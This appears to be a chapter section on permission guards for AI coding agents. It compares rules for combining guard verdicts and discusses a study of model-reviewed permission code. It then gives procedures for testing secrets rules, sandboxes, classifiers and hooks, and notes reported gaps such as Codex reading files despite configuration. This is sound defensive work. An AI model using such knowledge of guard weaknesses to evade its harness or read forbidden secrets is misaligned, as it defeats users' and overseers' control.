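### When the guards disagree

Guards can return different verdicts on the same action, so the harness needs a rule for combining them. It could block the action if any guard denies it. Where guards can also require approval, it could apply the strictest verdict, as Claude Code does with its allow, ask and deny rules and OpenHands does with its risk ratings. Or it could leave every disagreement to the user.

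To compare these rules, assume that two guards each miss 5% of harmful actions and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent. Under the strictest-verdict rule, each guard asks the user about half of the actions it flags and denies the rest. Assume also that a careful user makes the wrong choice on one prompt in ten.

| Rule | Harmful actions that run, careful user | Harmful actions that run, user who approves everything | Harmless actions refused, careful user | Harmless actions that cause a prompt |
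|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any denial wins | 0.25% | 0.25% | 9.75% | 0% |
| Strictest verdict wins | 3.0% | 27.6% | 5.4% | 4.8% |
| User decides disagreements | 1.2% | 9.75% | 1.2% | 9.5% |

Letting either guard block an action allows the fewest harmful actions through, but it also blocks harmless actions most often. Asking the user when the guards disagree seems like a good compromise if the user is careful, but it causes the most prompts, which may make the user less careful. If the user approves everything, this policy stops a harmful action only when both guards object.

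The 27.6% is high because a guard that asks instead of denying lets a careless user approve an action the guard had correctly flagged. The figure depends on how often the guards ask. In an unattended run, nobody can answer, and if the harness refuses when it gets no answer, all three rules give the same result as letting any denial block the action.

The best rule therefore depends on the action. The model seldom has a good reason to read the secrets file, so a single denial should be enough to block it. Deleting a folder is often legitimate, and the user may know which folders matter, so a prompt asking for approval is more useful there. OpenAI's network policy for its own use of Codex combines the two approaches. It allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

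Claude Code combines checks strictly even within a single guard. When a requested path goes through a symbolic link, a deny rule applies if either the link or the file it leads to matches, while an allow rule applies only if both match. Claude Code also confirms, when it opens the file, that the path still leads to the approved location. These checks address the false names and late changes described earlier.

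### What reviews of permission code find

Even a sound policy depends on code that passes verdicts and approvals between components. Kwon (2026), in *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development*, tested whether a language model could find faults in such code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed five files from open-source agents, each 100 to 219 lines long, twice. The first set of reviews used a detailed protocol with four topics and a second pass to challenge its own findings, and produced 49 findings. The other used a short instruction to find all design and security defects, and produced 47.

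The detailed review found that a Hermes file that passes approvals between components labelled an approval for one session "always". This translation error could turn a temporary permission into a lasting one. The same file turned any internal error into a denial, which is safe, but the component that receives the answer can't distinguish a fault from a real decision. In Goose, another coding agent, the review found that a language model was the only gate, with no fixed rule behind it.

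A model reported these 49 findings, and they may not all be real faults. A quality-assurance engineer had already read the files and listed eight problems. Of those eight, the detailed review found two fully and three partly, while the short review found none fully and four partly.

The advantage of the detailed protocol didn't last. When Kwon repeated the comparison in separate sessions, with scoring that hid which prompt had produced each review, the detailed reviews fully matched 6 of 24 possible items and the short ones 5 of 24. In a further test of 184 runs under strict scoring, the choice of model mattered more than the prompt, and the detailed prompt did no better than a single sentence. Kwon also withdraws an earlier claim about how the two reviews graded severity.

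The study has other weaknesses. It sorts the findings into four classes and claims that all 49 fit, but the class counts add up to 41. Two of the five files, an agent's instructions and a module that scores the age of the agent's memories, have little to do with permissions. Three of the engineer's eight problems concern the layout or completeness of the instructions file. The engineer also wasn't an expert programmer, so the list may omit serious security faults.

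The study can't show how common faults are in permission code or how many a model would find in a larger sample. Its results don't support treating a clean review as proof that the code is sound, because even the detailed reviews fully matched only a quarter of the items on a short list.

### Testing what actually happens

A correct setting may also fail to provide protection. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model*, a guide for the university's Codex users, warns that as of April 2026 Codex could read almost anything on the computer regardless of configuration, even though OpenAI's documentation described ways to stop it from reading files. The guide doesn't give a cause, and Codex may have changed since. Users can check their own installation by asking Codex to read a file that should be off limits.

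For the secrets rule, a developer can create a file with a made-up password that appears nowhere else, then try to read it by every route. The test fails if the password turns up in the agent's transcript. To test sending, the developer can run a small server and check whether the password arrives. Anthropic's staff used a similar marker after they shared the malicious prompt from the February exercise in the company's chat, where some internal agents could read it, so that they could tell whether an agent had picked up the prompt.

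It is important to confirm that each attempt took place, because the harness goes untested if the model declines to open the file. Fokou avoided this by sending harmful tool calls directly to the engine. A developer who can't do that can at least check the transcript for the tool call.

The next step is to turn off the guards one at a time. Testing the five attempts in the secrets table takes 20 runs, with one round with every guard on and three rounds with a different guard off in each. The results should match the table. For example, the file tool should be able to open the file when the tool rule is off. If it can't, another guard is protecting the file and the developer has misunderstood the system. If turning off a guard never changes a result, either that guard isn't working or another guard covers everything it does.

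A shared policy complicates this test because removing one rule can remove two guards. In Claude Code, deleting the secrets rule from the permission settings also removes the sandbox limit derived from it. To test the sandbox alone, the developer can deny access to the file only in the sandbox's own settings, which don't affect the file tool. To test the tool rule alone, the developer can restore the rule and turn off the sandbox.

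To test what happens when a guard fails, the developer can install a hook that never finishes, cut the classifier's connection, or remove a package that the sandbox needs, and record whether the action runs, stops or causes a prompt. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code should continue after the hook times out, refuse the action if it can't reach the classifier and, with default settings, show a warning and run without the sandbox. The developer should repeat these tests in an unattended run, where a prompt nobody can answer may lead to a different result.

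Twenty successful runs would show that the guards are connected and cover the expected routes, but showing that failures are rare would take thousands of tests, as Littlewood and colleagues calculated. The tests also need repeating after every update, because makers change these products every few weeks.

Dobrin and Chmiel found a similar need when they rewrote their decision component in another programming language. The old and new versions gave identical output on 1,000 fixed test cases, but a daily comparison on the live system found nine differences that the check on each proposed code change had missed.
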